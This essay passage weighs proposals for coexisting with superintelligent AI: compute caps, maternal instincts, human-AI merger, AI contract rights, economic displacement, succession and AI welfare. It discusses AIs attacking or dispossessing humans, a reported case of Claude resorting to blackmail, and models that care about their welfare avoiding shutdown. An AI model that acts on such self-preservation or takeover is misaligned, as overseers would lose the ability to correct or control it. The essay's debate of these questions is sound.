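Grauer's gorilla, the other kind of eastern gorilla, has declined by about 60 percent in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. It is presumably no less intelligent than the mountain gorilla. The two fared differently mostly because of what people did, since Grauer's gorillas live in a part of Congo with mining, farming and armed conflict. Senckenberg warns that mountain gorillas could quickly lose their gains if protection stopped, and ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reports that their numbers are growing but their forest isn't.

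If people were in the gorillas' position, their fate would depend on what a stronger party happened to value. But people design and train AI before it becomes powerful, while gorillas had no influence over what humans came to value. People can also make agreements, which gorillas can't. These differences are encouraging only if people know how to use them, and the main proposals for sharing the world with AI rely on one or the other.

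### AI kept as a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people shouldn't create a second species. He thinks AI becomes uncontrollable when one system combines high autonomy, high generality and superhuman intelligence. He would accept a program that designs medicines better than any chemist, or a general assistant that needs a person's approval at each step. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He would also make developers pay for any harm done by systems that combine all three properties, even if the developers had been careful.

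But an agent that can finish a month's work alone is worth more than a tool that keeps stopping to ask. Aguirre acknowledges the pressure to build such agents, since companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output and governments fear that a rival will build them first. Companies have kept building more autonomous systems since he wrote.

Aguirre replies that only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check who was using them and for what. This makes his plan more practical than banning a piece of mathematics. But a cap on computing would have to keep falling. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, roughly the rate the research group Epoch AI has estimated for language models, a cap that stayed the same would after five years allow work that once took 243 times as much computing.

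### Guardians and mergers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, doubts that people can keep smarter machines submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving them something like maternal instincts. A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and the baby has that control because its mother cares about it.

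An advantage of Hinton's idea is that it wouldn't fail as machines improved, since a more capable mother is usually better for the baby. But he admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct, which evolution shaped over many millions of years in animals that share half their genes with their young. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, objected to the comparison and said AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Another difficulty is that a good mother prepares her child to do without her, whereas people might need their AI guardian forever.

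Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, hoped humans and AI could avoid competing as two species by merging into one. In a 2017 blog post, he called a merger probably the best case for humanity. He thought it had already begun, since phones and search engines guide so much of what people do. A closer merger could connect brains to computers through implants, or replace the brain with a simulation.

Chess suggests why a merger might not last. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which program to trust and when. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner can add very little. A person with an implant might likewise slow the machine down, which would give fully artificial rivals an advantage. Simulating the brain could remove the delay, but philosophers disagree about whether the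 simulation would be the same person or only a copy. People who couldn't afford to merge, or didn't want to, would still share the world with something smarter than themselves.

### Contracts and property for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. Their main reason is human safety, and their argument doesn't require AIs to have feelings.

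Suppose people share the world with AIs that have different aims, and each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking might mean switching the AIs off or retraining them. The table gives invented payoffs, with the people's listed first.

| | AIs leave people alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AIs alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1. But if they could trade for years, peace might give each side 6 instead of 3, and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, so rights that let them trade would make peace possible but not certain. Salib and Goldstein think a bare promise not to harm AIs would achieve less, because AIs would have little reason to believe it.

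The proposal works only while trade is worth more to the AIs than taking what people have. Stronger parties have often broken agreements when that changed. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Robbing one group of owners would make all the others nervous. This may be true if AIs and people belong to the same legal system and depend on it equally. But Americans kept their own property safe for generations after taking the Black Hills from the Sioux, because they easily distinguished Sioux property from their own.

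### Could people live by trade?

People might hope that comparative advantage would always give AIs a reason to trade with them. The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 pages or weave 10 baskets, while a person can translate one page or weave one basket. Each page sells for 5 cents. The machine translates ten fewer pages, worth 50 cents, for each basket it weaves, but the person translates only one fewer, worth 5 cents. If the person weaves a basket and sells it to the machine's owner for 25 cents, the person earns five times as much as by translating, and the owner saves 25 cents.

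But the owner will never pay more than 50 cents for a basket, because the machine can make one for that. The same limit applies to other work. If the machine can do an hour of a person's work for 50 cents, the person's wage can't exceed 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but a person who needs two dollars an hour to survive will still starve.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

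Some economists, such as Noah Smith, are more hopeful because computing power is limited. If demand raised the price of an hour of machine time from $5 to $50, a basket would cost $5 to make by machine, and people could earn a living by weaving them. But high prices encourage companies to build more machines. If the cost of machine work then fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the highest possible wage would drop from $5 to about 31 cents in two years.

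The cost of living might fall too. Machines that cost 50 cents an hour to run could grow food for very little, unless data centres and solar farms drove up the price of land and energy. People would also keep any jobs that customers wanted a human to do, such as playing professional chess. But to live comfortably, most people would probably need income from sources other than work, such as shares, land or government payments. Many people own very little, and all such income depends on laws that the AIs, or whoever controls them, would have to respect.

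### Succession

Some people would accept AI taking humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in 1988. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. On this view, people have no right to hold back a more capable successor, just as parents have no right to stop their children from surpassing them.

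Parents usually hope their children will surpass them, but they don't expect to be pushed out of the house. Few of the eight billion people alive now have agreed to be replaced. Succession would also be a disaster by almost anyone's standards if the successors felt nothing. Bostrom imagines a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he calls a "Disneyland without children". Sutton's argument is much more persuasive if the successors have good lives and leave people room to live theirs, but that arrangement is closer to coexistence than to succession.

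### What people could lose under a kind ruler

Aguirre thinks that even if a superintelligence gave people good health, plenty of money and as much safety as they wanted, they would still have lost something important, because "the future would belong to it, not us".

Kwame Nkrumah's movement for independence in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, used the slogan "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". Colonised people had good reason to doubt that their rulers cared about their interests, so their preference for self-government doesn't show what they would have thought of a ruler who did. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks they would be unfree even under such a ruler. A slave whose master never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time. People would be in the same position if an AI could overrule them whenever it liked, even if it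 never did.

If an AI governed, people would lose the ability to change their government together, though in practice the loss might be hard to notice. A voter in a country of 100 million people has almost no influence over its government, and billions of people live under governments they can't vote out. An AI might leave them freer in their daily lives than their present rulers do. Still, people have often wanted the ability to change their government badly enough to risk their lives for it.

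People might also feel that their efforts no longer mattered. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". But most players of Go and chess carried on, and chess became more popular after computers had far surpassed everyone. This suggests that people can enjoy being good at something without being the best. That is less reassuring for people who value their work for its results. A medical researcher trying to find a cure would get little comfort from enjoying the research if a machine were about to find the cure first.

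### What people might owe to AI

The discussion so far has treated people as the weaker party, but people now decide how AIs are trained, copied and switched off. Those decisions matter morally if AIs can suffer. Many philosophers think a being deserves moral consideration if it can suffer, whatever it is made of. Others think only living things can be conscious, in which case no computer program could be wronged.

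Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious, so Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, compare the ways society could be right or wrong about it. They think the worst outcome would be to believe wrongly that AIs aren't conscious, because people could then cause suffering on an enormous scale without knowing it. The next worst would be to believe wrongly that AIs are conscious and sacrifice the interests of people and animals to things that feel nothing. The researchers recommend that nobody try to build conscious AI. The advice is sensible, but a company could still create it by accident.

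In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider what would follow if some AIs did have feelings. A mind that ran much faster than ours could fit years of happy experience into a day, and its owner could make a million copies of it. If society tried to create as much happiness as possible, it might have to give such minds nearly everything. And if every copy could vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election by making more voters.

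Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise might require little sacrifice from either side. If AI made the economy a million times larger and digital minds received 99.99 percent of it, people would still have a hundred times as much as the whole world has today. The hard parts would be ensuring that the digital minds never wanted the rest and verifying that they had feelings.

In *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024), the first essay in a series on "otherness" and control, Carlsmith summarizes the second species argument in one sentence: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He also worries about how people will treat the AIs they invent. He wants people to be gentle towards AIs without forgetting that an unfamiliar mind may not be gentle in return. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and spent thirteen summers among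 them, until a bear killed him in 2003. Later in the series, Carlsmith argues for extending to AIs some of the tolerance that lets people with different values live side by side.

AI companies have begun to disagree publicly about whether to protect their models' welfare. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, which took effect in November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the rule applies only to extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard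 to control.

If Suleyman is right that AIs feel nothing, Anthropic's ban does almost no harm, since few customers have a good reason to torment a chatbot. His warning about training is more serious, because a model that cares about its own welfare has a reason to avoid being switched off. Anthropic itself blamed Claude's blackmail on stories about self-preserving machines. But a model could also learn from how people treat AIs that humans and AIs are enemies. And if AIs can suffer, training them to deny it would only make the suffering harder to detect.

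### Is human dominance worth keeping?

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that giving a being's interests more weight just because it belongs to our species is a prejudice, like racism. If he is right, human dominance has no special value of its own, and people should judge it by what it does for everyone affected, including animals it has harmed, such as Grauer's gorillas.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who understand us very well and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. If a person agreed with the aliens and offered to help them, Williams thought the proper response would be to ask, "Which side are you on?" In his view, people may defend themselves without first proving that they matter to the universe. But his argument supports resisting removal much better than it supports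 ruling over everything else.

Much of the appeal of human dominance is that it lets people decide their own future. In principle, they could do that without deciding the future of other species or of AIs. Denmark and Sweden fought each other for centuries, but today neither rules the other, and people commute between them by bridge. But the two countries are evenly matched, unlike people and a superintelligence. Without some lasting limit on the stronger side, people might have to choose between dominating and being dominated.

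Even someone who sees no value in human dominance itself has a reason not to give it up quickly, because people who keep control can hand it over later but may never get it back once they lose it. Aguirre accepts that people might one day want to build more independent AIs, provided that humanity as a whole makes the decision and understands how to do it safely. Waiting also harms patients whom a superintelligence might have cured and any AIs that can already suffer.
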